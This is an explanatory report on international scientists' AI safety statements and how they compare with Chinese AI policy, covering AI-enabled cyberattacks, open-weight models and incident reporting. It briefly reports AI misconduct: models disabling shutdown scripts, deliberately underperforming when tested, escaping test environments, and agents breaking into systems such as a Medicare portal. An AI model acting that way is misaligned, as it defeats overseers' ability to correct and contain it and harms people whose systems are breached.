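The company with the hospital agent would keep the Chinese pledge by running its 3,000 tests and comparing the results with its own baseline before releasing the agent. If the results were worrying, its managers would decide what to do, probably while a competitor was preparing a similar product, and they could still release the agent. Under the strict version of the Venice framework, the same tests would be only the start of the argument, and the company could not release the agent until outside experts accepted the rest, so doubt would delay the release.

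China would also need someone to review the safety cases. Its leaders called for an "AI safety supervision system" in 2024, and many observers expected a testing institute to follow. According to AI Frontiers, CnAISDA, the network that emerged, has so far been more a platform for international engagement than a supervisor. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory have more of the technical skill, but neither the pledge nor the laboratory's framework gives them the right to see a company's internal records or refuse a release. China's binding rules on AI are separate from both documents.

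## Why did the 2026 London statement turn to AI-enabled attacks?

The scientists who met at the Royal Society in April 2026 thought AI was about to give criminals and terrorists abilities that only governments had before. They forecast that within a year attackers "with minimal capacity" would have some state-level cyberattack capabilities, and warned that biological misuse would soon follow. AI-enabled attacks have since become much more common. But the attackers British officials have seen are exploiting old weaknesses, and nobody has yet shown that an amateur can do what a state's hackers can.

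### From deception to misuse

Nine months earlier, IDAIS had gathered scientists in Shanghai to discuss AI systems that deceive people. The London statement is mainly about people who use obedient systems to do harm. The signatories returned to loss of control only at the end, where they wrote that events in cybersecurity should serve as a warning of it.

The timing helps explain the change. On 7 April, ten days before the meeting, Anthropic restricted public access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). The London signatories wrote that frontier systems could now find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, though they did not name a model.

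Chinese and Western experts were already discussing the subject before Mythos. In February 2026, Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua held talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. Misuse of AI by non-state actors was one of the main topics, and in March the Tsinghua centre published a report on it with a chapter by Xiao. In *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference*, Jiang (2026) also noted that European and American experts were converging on this worry. Brookings and Fu Ying's centre have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and members of both delegations wrote together about such misuse in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*.

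Criminals and terrorists are probably also an easier subject for two rival powers to discuss. Both governments want to stop gangs from shutting down their hospitals, and they can talk about that threat without admitting that their own AI systems might escape control. The drawback is that the signatories said little about what governments themselves do with the same tools.

### Is the forecast coming true?

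The signatories argued that AI reduces the skill needed to cause harm and increases how much harm people can cause. In cybersecurity, someone who could never have written an attack can ask an AI agent for one, and a skilled group can attack many targets at once. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* makes the same argument about biology.

The forecast runs until April 2027, and so far attacks have increased as the signatories expected. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. A public tracker, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), lists 177 attacks for 2026 up to 17 November, compared with 80 for all of 2025. The AI reportedly carried out part of the attack itself in 79 of the 2026 cases, up from 13 in 2025. The tracker counts published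 reports, so closer attention to such attacks may explain part of the increase.

Some attacks no longer need a person to direct them. In November, Google described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish (Otto, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026). The hackers' system compares widely used software before and after a security fix, identifies the flaw, writes an attack and launches it. The same month, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, including two on operators of critical infrastructure, though without major disruption (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026).

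There is much less evidence for the central claim, about who the attackers are and what they can do. Google did not say whether the Russian speakers worked for a state, and nobody knows who was behind the Swiss attacks. The NCSC says the attackers it has seen exploit no new weaknesses, and that their tools do what a typical attacker could already do, but faster and more cheaply. Attacking many poorly secured systems quickly is a serious threat, but it takes less skill than breaking into a well-secured one.

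There are some signs of more advanced attacks. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. This count doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI or how skilled they were. In October, Sabin's *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (2026) reported new research on the kind of target that worried the signatories most. In December, the NCSC's assessment became more urgent in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

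The signatories did not say which state-level capabilities they meant, so in April 2027 people may still disagree about whether the forecast came true. An amateur using an AI agent to shut down a power grid would clearly confirm it, but more ordinary break-ins would not.

They gave no date for biological attacks. They wrote that within two years, frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at answering open questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. By mid-2025, AI could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. An attacker would still have to complete every step and get the materials, so there is good reason to expect cyberattacks first.

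### What would governments and developers do?

Under the London proposals, if a developer's new model could find unknown flaws in a common operating system, the developer's government would have specialists who could test the model themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos in April and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The signatories wanted all the leading AI countries to be able to run such tests, for biological as well as cyber risks. If China had its own testers, it would depend less on American companies' assurances, though it would still need access to their models.

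A result above an agreed threshold would trigger further testing and delay the release. Governments and developers would set the thresholds together and write them into a "legal compact", because the signatories thought voluntary promises were not enough. They did not define the term, which could mean a treaty between states or a contract between a government and its developers. The Chinese translation uses a word that usually means a contract. A contract would be quicker to agree but would not bind foreign competitors.

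During the delay, the developer would give trusted defenders early access so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had the same tool. This works only if people install the fixes promptly. The system that Google discovered uses fixes to find the flaws, so releasing many fixes at once could expose organisations that are slow to update. Early access would also have done little about many of the recent British cases, in which attackers used passwords left in code or services that required no login. Operators have to correct such mistakes themselves. The signatories also asked governments to speed up the protection of critical systems.

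Governments and companies would also share threat indicators, such as internet addresses or patterns of activity that reveal an attack. Google's discovery shows why this sharing has to cross borders, since an American company found signs that Russian-speaking hackers were targeting French websites. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues in its proposal for a new international framework that cross-border reporting of real misuse has lagged behind model testing.

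European agencies may be starting to close that gap. In one week in November, the Swiss, Italian and British agencies all warned about the same kind of attack tools and gave several of the same names. Sharing between Washington and Beijing would be much harder. Otto writes that Google also found a group linked to China building an automated attack system, probably for espionage. American officials would worry that indicators sent to Beijing could help such a group hide.

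The most concrete measure for biology is mandatory screening of synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order would have to check whether a requested sequence could help someone build a dangerous pathogen. The signatories wanted countries to coordinate on this, which matters because a terrorist would need only one supplier that didn't check. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, but it would work less well against an AI-designed pathogen whose DNA did not resemble anything on the supplier's list of dangerous sequences.

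In Venice, the signatories had concentrated on how states would respond to a severe incident, whatever its cause. The London measures mainly aim to prevent deliberate attacks, and include neither an international body nor a joint contingency plan. They would have done little about the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal, because the agent was internal to the company and nobody had intended an attack. A government would need both sets of measures, because once an attack has shut down hospitals in several countries, officials need to know whom to call, and a rule about delaying new models does not help them.

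### Would China delay its open models?

The London signatories wrote that delays are particularly important for open-weight models because developers cannot take back a release. Chinese policy favours such releases. In July 2026, three months after the London meeting, President Xi told the World AI Conference that countries should encourage open source. The *Chair's Statement* from the conference called for encouraging it responsibly while respecting companies' own choices.

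The following month, the state-run Global Times celebrated the open release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) calls it the world's largest open-source model and presents it as a sign of national strength.

These positions are partly compatible. A Chinese developer could first offer a model through its own website, let defenders fix the flaws the model finds, and publish the weights a few months later. That would be responsible by most standards. But the signatories wanted the law to require this delay, while the conference left the choice to companies.

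The London request for identity checks is harder to reconcile with open source. Developers of models with the most advanced cyberattack abilities would have to restrict access, for example by checking who their users are. They cannot do this once people have downloaded the weights, so the strongest hacking models could not be open until defences had caught up. This would affect Chinese developers more than the leading American ones, which mostly keep their weights private.

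To keep models open while limiting biological risks, the signatories suggested removing dangerous material from the training data so that the models never learn it. They expected this to slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but not to be enough in the long term. Someone with the removed data could train a model on it later, so the signatories also asked governments to help secure the most worrying datasets.

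The recent attacks give both sides some support. The NCSC attributes their low cost largely to widely available hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to companies' models, so attackers would still have a source if open models were restricted. However, a company can cut off a reseller when it finds one, which it can't do with a model someone has already downloaded. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, reported the International AI Safety Report's warning that developers cannot recall open-weight models.

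Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the London statement even though it is awkward for Chinese industry. Their signing is some evidence of their independence, though Beijing has not publicly rejected the idea of a short delay.

### How do the Chinese and English texts differ?

Tsinghua AIR published the English original with an official Chinese translation. The translation keeps the passage on open-weight models intact, including the preference for a legal compact over voluntary promises alone, but it differs from the original in several other places.

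| Subject | English | Chinese, in literal translation |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | Trillions of dollars and millions of lives | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives |
| Attackers in the forecast | Non-state actors "with minimal capacity" | Non-state actors with extremely limited resources |
| Some damage from cyberattacks | Now likely | Now hard to avoid |
| Significant damage in the coming year | Likely | Possible or likely, as the Chinese word covers both |
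| Non-state actors | Includes individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities able and willing to misuse AI | Individuals or groups acting without government authorisation, for ideological, economic or other motives |

The difference in the figures for what is at stake is probably a mistake. The Chinese version gives about a tenth of the money and ten times as many lives, and it is hard to think of a political reason to change them in opposite directions. Chinese expresses large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million, so translators can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The changes to the warnings about damage do not follow a political pattern either, since one strengthens the warning and the other may weaken it. Nothing in the two texts shows that Chinese officials edited the translation or that Chinese and Western signatories disagreed.

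The description of the attackers affects what would count as a correct forecast. An expert hacker with no money has extremely limited resources, but "minimal capacity" seems to mean an amateur. Tsinghua IIIS uses the phrase "minimal technical capacity" in its own English summary, which supports the amateur reading.

If governments copied the two definitions of non-state actors into an agreement, they could disagree about whether it covered hired hackers. If a government hired a private company to break into a foreign power grid, the company would seem to be a non-state actor under the English definition, but it would not be one under the Chinese definition because it had the government's authorisation.

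## Which of the proposals appear in official Chinese policy?

Chinese leaders have come closest to the scientists' proposals on emergency preparedness. President Xi Jinping has called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI, and a standards committee under China's internet regulator has warned since 2024 that AI could escape human control. But of nine main requests in the IDAIS statements, only model registration and incident reporting have counterparts in rules that bind Chinese companies, and officials wrote those rules mainly to control online content and protect computer networks. Safety cases seem to have no official counterpart.

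Officials and scientists can use the same words without borrowing them from each other, so a match between two texts does not show who influenced whom.

### What officials have said since 2023

Chinese diplomats were discussing AI emergencies before the first dialogue. On 18 July 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that countries should establish "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" to prevent risks beyond human control, China Daily reported. The same speech included the line about a stop button. According to MIRI, Zhang also asked for testing and evaluation throughout AI's life cycle. He did not say who would run the mechanisms or what would trigger them.

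In October 2023, the Chinese government published the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short diplomatic text addressed to all countries. It called for tests that sort AI systems by level of risk, and for a "rapid and effective response". Developers were to keep AI under human control and ensure that it could be audited, supervised and traced. The government also supported talks at the United Nations on an international body to govern AI. Much of the rest concerns matters such as sovereignty, personal data and equal access to the technology for developing countries.

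The Communist Party called for an "AI safety supervision system" in July 2024 at the Third Plenum, a meeting of its Central Committee that set out reforms for the following years. The call takes up half a sentence, directly after cybersecurity, in a paragraph that also covers disaster relief, food and medicines.

Two months later, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the first detailed official account of AI risks. It released this AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 to put the 2023 Initiative into practice, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English text from a European standards office in China. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) explains that the committee could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own,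 copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In the first two Beijing red lines, the scientists wanted to forbid AI from copying itself and seeking power, while TC260 described these as things that might happen one day.

In April 2025, Xi told a Politburo study session on AI that China should build systems for technological monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. On 26 July, the World AI Conference in Shanghai released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals for international cooperation. According to Concordia AI, the plan's safety measures include emergency response, a global framework for sharing information about threats, and shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests. The plan is the official Chinese text closest to the Venice statement's list of measures. However, it appeared under the conference's name rather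 than the central government's, and nobody has publicly named the ministries that would carry it out.

TC260 revised its framework in September 2025. According to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), it drafted the second version with research institutes and leading companies. The new version had a more alarming scenario, in which AI makes a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. TC260 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In a commentary on the regulator's website, an expert explained that this principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival, and wrote of "AI breaking loose". In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the document about loss of control and the abuse of open-source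 models.

In May 2026, the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent, and at recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

Two months later Xi gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference, where the premier had spoken in the two previous years. DigiChina's *Forum* took this as a sign of how much attention the government was paying to AI. Xi called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). The words are almost the same as in April 2025, but this time he was speaking to other countries about what they should all do. In the English text that MIRI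 quotes, he also said that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The ministry's summary omits that sentence. The conference's *Chair's Statement* also refers to human control, but it does not bind the governments that attended.

TC260 published the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the principle on loss of control now repeats Xi's list almost word for word, including risk warning, emergency response and the aim that AI always remain under human control. As in an earlier version, the committee also wants to study common guidelines for catastrophic risks. The 2026 version adds a warning that AI has begun to speed up its own development. TC260 writes that people need to watch whether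 the pace and direction of this development could exceed what they can foresee and control.

The 2026 version also treats some of these dangers as already present. TC260 describes reports of a model that disabled a shutdown script to continue its task, and of models that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems. It names no companies, but The Straits Times mentions a similar case from July, in which escaped OpenAI agents carried out an intrusion.

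### How the requests compare

These documents differ a lot in legal weight. Party decisions and Xi's speeches tell ministries what to work on, but they don't bind companies as laws do. TC260's framework is guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the framework is not compulsory but that regulators can measure companies against it, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Companies therefore have some reason to follow it.

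Two sets of binding Chinese rules are also relevant to the scientists' requests. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to file the algorithms behind certain services offered to the public with the regulator. The measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents have been in force since November 2025.

The last column of the table rates how close the content is, whatever the legal force.

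| Request | Closest official Chinese text | Date | Legal force | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model registration | Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Binding | Partial: covers public services, whatever the model can do |
| Incident reporting | Measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents | November 2025 | Binding | Partial: covers damage to networks, with no duty to tell other countries |
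| Contingency plans | Xi's call for emergency response systems, repeated in Framework 3.0 | July and September 2026 | Political direction and guidance | Partial: no joint plan with other countries |
| Tripwires | Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Guidance | Weak: developers should block bad behaviour, but no agreed condition triggers a set response |
| International body | Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | Agreement among the member states | Partial: mostly about development, without the United States |
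| Red lines | List of risks in Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance | Close in subject, weak as a rule |
| Safety cases | Testing by level of risk, in the Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Diplomatic proposal | None: the developer does not have to prove safety |
| Independent audit | Outside checks described by officials presenting Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance | Partial |
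| Cross-border verification | Mutually recognised safety tests, in the Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | Diplomatic proposal | Weak |

### One word for safety and security

Some of these matches look closer in English than they are, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In English, AI safety usually means preventing an AI system from causing harm, and security means protecting something from an attacker. A Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean either or both.

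Translators render *anquan* as either "safety" or "security". On the cover of the 2026 framework, it is "Safety" in the title and part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* calls the previous version a "security" framework, although TC260's English title has "Safety". In the foreign ministry's translation, Xi asks for AI that is "secure and controllable". TC260 copied the Chinese phrase from him, but its translators generally prefer "safety".

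*Anquan* also covers a wide range of risks. In the 2026 framework, they include a model that deceives its testers, a chatbot that produces illegal content, and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips. The day before the framework's release, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI *anquan*. His worry about foreigners using AI against China overlaps with the London statement on AI-enabled attacks, but it has little to do with a Chinese developer losing control of its own model.

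More specific terms, such as "human control", "catastrophic risks" and "loss of control", are better evidence, though "loss of control" also has an everyday meaning in Chinese. The guidelines on agents list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software flaws, which suggests a malfunction more than a takeover. In the 2026 framework, TC260 uses the same Chinese word for a single malfunctioning warehouse robot that causes a chain of accidents. But TC260 also writes about threats to "human survival and development", and the 2024 scenario describes AI competing with humans for control, which goes beyond a malfunction. Some of the official language therefore refers to the same danger that worries the scientists.

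In January 2026, researchers at CAICT, the ministry's research body, wrote that AI *anquan* differs from network and data security because the risks come from more places, testing is harder, and traditional methods of managing security fit poorly. This is a problem for China's two binding counterparts, which both grew out of those traditional methods.

### What the binding rules cover

Under the Interim Measures, a company must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm if it offers the public in China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Because the duty depends on the audience, it can apply to a chatbot with modest abilities but not to a far more powerful model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

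The scientists wanted registration to depend on capability instead. The Chinese rule would not cover a dangerous training run or an internal agent like the one that broke into the Medicare portal. However, many companies must already complete a process with the regulator before they can offer a model to the public. Adding tests for cyberattack or biological abilities to that process would be much easier than creating a new system.

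China's incident rules are stricter than the Venice proposal in one respect, because they set reporting deadlines and the proposal has none. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a fairly serious cybersecurity incident within an hour, and most other network operators must do so within four hours. But the duty falls mainly on whoever runs the damaged network, and it depends on the damage caused. An AI system that deceived its developer or ignored an order to stop might never appear in a report if it didn't disrupt a network.

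The Chinese reporting rules also have a gap for incidents abroad. In August 2026, according to The Straits Times, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Because the computers were British, the rules probably did not require Moonshot to report the incident. They also do not require the Chinese authorities to warn another country when a Chinese model causes trouble there, although such warnings were the main purpose of incident reporting in the Venice scheme.

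A broader law could fill some of these gaps. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 mentions AI, but it only commits the state in general terms to monitoring risks and supervising AI. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up its research into wider AI legislation. Because that work is still at the research stage, a law is probably not close to passing.

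### Emergency response without a shared plan

An existing administrative system supports the official statements on emergencies. Since the early 2000s, China has organised its disaster response around a single model called "One Plan, Three Systems". *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) presents this model as a foundation for handling AI risks. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI among the risks. Officials who wanted a contingency plan for an AI disaster would therefore know how to write one and which offices to involve.

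The Venice signatories wanted several countries to write a plan together. When Xi called on all countries to build emergency response systems, he was asking each to prepare its own. That would be useful, but an official in Canberra would still not know whom to call in Beijing. The Action Plan is more international. Its framework for sharing threat information resembles what the signatories asked for in London, but it is still only an idea because no body has been named to run it.

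Emergency handling within companies is also covered only by guidance so far. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state broadcaster's website, explains that companies should improve their emergency procedures so that they can find a problem, locate its source and deal with it. The report lists this under companies' own responsibility and does not mention a duty to tell the government.

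Xi has spoken of "early warning", but he has not said what condition should set off a response, or what the response should be. The official Chinese translation of the Venice statement used a similar phrase for tripwires, so someone who compares only the Chinese texts could easily conclude, mistakenly, that Xi had endorsed tripwires.

The guidelines on agents are a little closer to the proposals. Under them, developers should be able to notice and block an agent's bad behaviour as it happens, which OpenAI failed to do in the Medicare case. On this point the Chinese guidance would have helped more than the Venice emergency scheme, provided developers applied it to the agents they use internally. But each developer decides what counts as improper behaviour and when to step in.

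### Official risks and the scientists' red lines

TC260 shares nearly all the concerns on the Beijing list. Its 2024 and 2025 scenarios include self-replication and the pursuit of power. The 2026 version adds models that deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions, and agents that decide on their own to launch a cyberattack while pursuing a legitimate task. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, the committee also recognises that AI could give malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction.

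TC260's wording is sometimes clearer than the scientists'. The Beijing statement uses the vague word "unduly", while TC260 describes a model that obtains system permissions and outside resources "without authorisation", which an inspector could check.

But TC260 lists these behaviours as risks for developers to reduce. A developer may still release a model that can copy itself, while the Beijing signatories wanted nobody to build one. TC260 grades risks by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it spreads, then matches precautions to the grade. Even the highest grade calls for precautions rather than a ban. The level of intelligence could eventually serve as something like the early-warning thresholds from Venice.

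The phrase "red lines" appears in Chinese discussion of the 2026 framework, but with a different meaning. In the fuller version of the television interview with Wen, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer says the framework draws red lines for downloading and using open-source models. Those lines limit what people may do with a model, whereas the Beijing red lines limit what the model itself may do or be able to do.

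TC260 shares the London signatories' worry about open models. It writes that users may remove or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms and that developers cannot repair every copy. In the same passage it also criticises closed models, because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders have trouble checking them. Unlike the scientists, TC260 does not single out open releases for delay.

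### The new organization in Shanghai

China has done the most on the request for an international body. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement with China to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with many Asian and African countries, according to DW. China went from supporting talks about a body in 2023 to hosting one less than three years later.

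WAICO's work so far looks quite different from that of the body the scientists proposed in Venice, which would concentrate on national safety rules. When China first proposed WAICO in 2025, its three goals were cooperation on innovation, wider access to AI, and coordinated governance. In his 2026 speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places, regional centres for AI applications, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. These are worthwhile for countries with few AI specialists.

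The United States also has not joined WAICO, so WAICO could not oversee the developers of several of the most capable models. It could still become useful for safety, since TC260 expects it to help countries align their rules and technical standards. For instance, it could collect incident reports from its members. WAICO could take on the Venice proposals, but China has not yet given it that task.

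For verification, China officially proposes mutual recognition of safety tests, in which one country accepts the results of another's tests. This saves developers from repeating the same test in each market. But it depends on countries trusting each other's testers, and the scientists wanted verification because the United States and China lack that trust.

### Would China accept penalties on trade?

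One of the scientists' ideas, using access to global markets to enforce safety rules, conflicts with official Chinese policy. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, China rejected exclusive groups and opposed using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to block other countries' AI. Xi repeated the general point in 2026, when he urged countries to oppose stretching national security too far in AI.

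The conflict is only partial. A penalty that China and other countries had agreed on in advance would not be unilateral, and China accepts trade rules with penalties in other areas. But American chip restrictions have made Beijing suspicious of any trade barrier justified by safety, so it would probably react badly to a proposal that started with market access.

A more helpful part of China's Initiative states that companies offering AI in another country should strictly follow that country's laws and accept its jurisdiction. If Australia required developers to report incidents quickly, a Chinese company selling there could not easily cite its own government's policy as a reason to refuse.

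### Who has to show that a model is safe?

Official thinking has moved some way towards independent audits. According to CNR, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the 2026 framework, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. If the third parties and regulators have real access to company records, this could come close to the audits the scientists requested at Ditchley.

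Outside safety assessment in China is weaker than that at present. Chinese standards allow developers to commission assessments, The Straits Times reports, so a company can often choose whether to have one and who does it. Third parties also cannot verify much without good tests. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the internet regulator, acknowledged that China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of safety guardrails.

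No layer of this system amounts to a safety case. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests honestly without knowing whether the results show that the model is safe.

The gap reflects a difference in priorities. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and tells regulators to be tolerant and leave room for mistakes in controlled trials, but to act promptly against serious dangers, including threats to human survival. Under that approach, a developer can normally go ahead until someone finds a danger, whereas the scientists wanted the developer of a very capable model to wait until it had shown there was no such danger.

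## Did the scientists' statements influence Chinese policy?

The scientists probably influenced who speaks for China on AI safety abroad, but nobody has shown that an IDAIS statement changed a Chinese rule or plan. Several signatories helped found CnAISDA, a government-backed network whose launch document repeats some of their ideas. At home, officials were already calling for human control and emergency response before the first statement came out, and they had their own reasons.

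### Four tests of influence

A government can adopt an idea after scientists propose it without having got it from them. Four tests help to tell influence from coincidence:

- Timing: the scientists made the proposal before officials did.
- Wording: officials used terms or details that they are unlikely to have found elsewhere.
- Access: records show that the proposal reached people who make policy.
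- Difference: officials would probably have acted differently without the proposal.

A policy coming after a statement is the weakest evidence of influence, since many people were writing about the same dangers in the same years. The scientists' access to officials shows only that officials had a chance to listen. It matters most whether the statements changed what the government did, but this is also the hardest to establish, because it takes drafts, minutes or memoirs from inside the government, or at least a policy that officials had no other reason to adopt.

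The scientists' influence on Chinese policy is less clear than it would be if the Venice signatories had briefed China's internet regulator and, six months later, the regulator had demanded a safety case from any developer whose model passed an early-warning threshold. The scientists would then deserve much of the credit, because no Chinese official had asked for that before.

| Proposal | Timing | Wording | Access | Difference |
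|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness | Officials were first on warning and response, scientists on a joint plan | Only general terms match | No known briefing between the Venice statement and Xi's April 2025 remarks | Unlikely |
| Red lines | Scientists were first, by a few months | Some of the same dangers, but no ban | Briefing in Beijing, March 2024 | Possible for the official list of risks |
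| Developer assurances | Scientists were first on safety cases | No match | Briefings in Beijing and Shanghai | No matching policy to explain |

### Which officials did the scientists meet?

Nearly everything known about the scientists' sessions with senior officials after the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues comes from the organisers, in accounts such as *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The organisers depend on grants and have an interest in reporting success. Still, the sessions very likely took place, because the organisers would be unlikely to invent a meeting with so many well-known participants. Their accounts don't show whether the officials had any say over AI policy.

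Geoffrey Hinton's meetings in July 2025 are better documented, because the Chinese side published summaries. According to Concordia AI, Hinton met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and one of the Politburo's 24 members, just before the World AI Conference. Andrew Yao, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie of Microsoft also attended. During the conference, Hinton met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and told him that AI "must remain under human control".

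These meetings gave two signatories direct access to a member of China's top leadership. But the summaries do not say which risks they discussed, and Chen's remarks seem to draw more on Xi than on Hinton. Chen spoke of steering AI towards a "beneficial, safe, and fair future". Xi had used the same three adjectives in remarks to the Politburo three months earlier, as Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, noted in a forum for DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. A provincial leader who repeats the president's wording to a foreign guest is showing loyalty, so Chen's remarks are not evidence of whether he listened to the guest.

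Private advice could matter more than any of these meetings. Xue Lan advises the State Council and Zeng Yi sits on a national committee on AI governance, so either could pass on an idea from a dialogue without naming its source. Such influence would leave almost no public trace, so it is hard to confirm or rule out.

### The expert who briefed the Politburo

Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, was the expert who lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025. He is not on any of the first four lists of signatories that IDAIS published. Tsinghua's accounts of the London meeting do not give a full list, but that meeting took place a year after the lecture.

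Helen Toner of Georgetown University, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, took the choice of Zheng as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in the latest models. Zheng works on computer vision and pattern recognition, an older branch of machine learning. Toner was also struck by how closely the official summary of the session followed past party messages, with no mention of large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence.

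Three months later Zheng sounded much more like the signatories. In a keynote at the World AI Conference, he warned that once AI controls its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI noted that he had not spoken publicly about such risks before. He may have reached this view himself or picked it up from colleagues who had attended the dialogues. Nobody outside the Politburo meeting knows whether he said anything similar there.

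Even if he did, Xi's remarks may not have come from the lecture. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society points out in the forum that experts inform the leaders at study sessions, but Xi also uses the sessions to tell industry and the bureaucracy what he wants. The lecture is the best-documented case of a scientist addressing China's top leaders in these years, and the man who gave it had signed none of the statements.

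### How CnAISDA came about

The signatories' clearest achievement is a Chinese AI safety institute. Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and some Chinese experts soon wanted one too. Singer and colleagues trace the first public sign of this interest to the June 2024 annual conference of the Beijing Academy of AI, which had co-hosted the Beijing dialogue three months earlier. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had signed the Ditchley statement, spoke on a panel about AI safety, and several Chinese panellists responded with enthusiasm for a Chinese institute.

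Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up rival institutions, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", then showed a slide with a similar name at the United Nations in September. The body that appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris, was a coalition of most of the contenders rather than a single winner picked by the government. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the launch.

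For five months, the only evidence of official support for CnAISDA was statements by its own leaders. Then Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, said publicly that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI called this the first confirmation by an official.

CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad, though it also advises the government. At its launch it had no visible staff or budget, its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. It does not test models, but some of its members do. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

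Its launch document echoes the wording of the IDAIS statements more closely than any other text with official backing. It calls for scientific consensus on red lines, for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, and for the means to curb the "proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The Venice statement includes the same thresholds, and the Beijing statement makes a very similar request about dangerous models.

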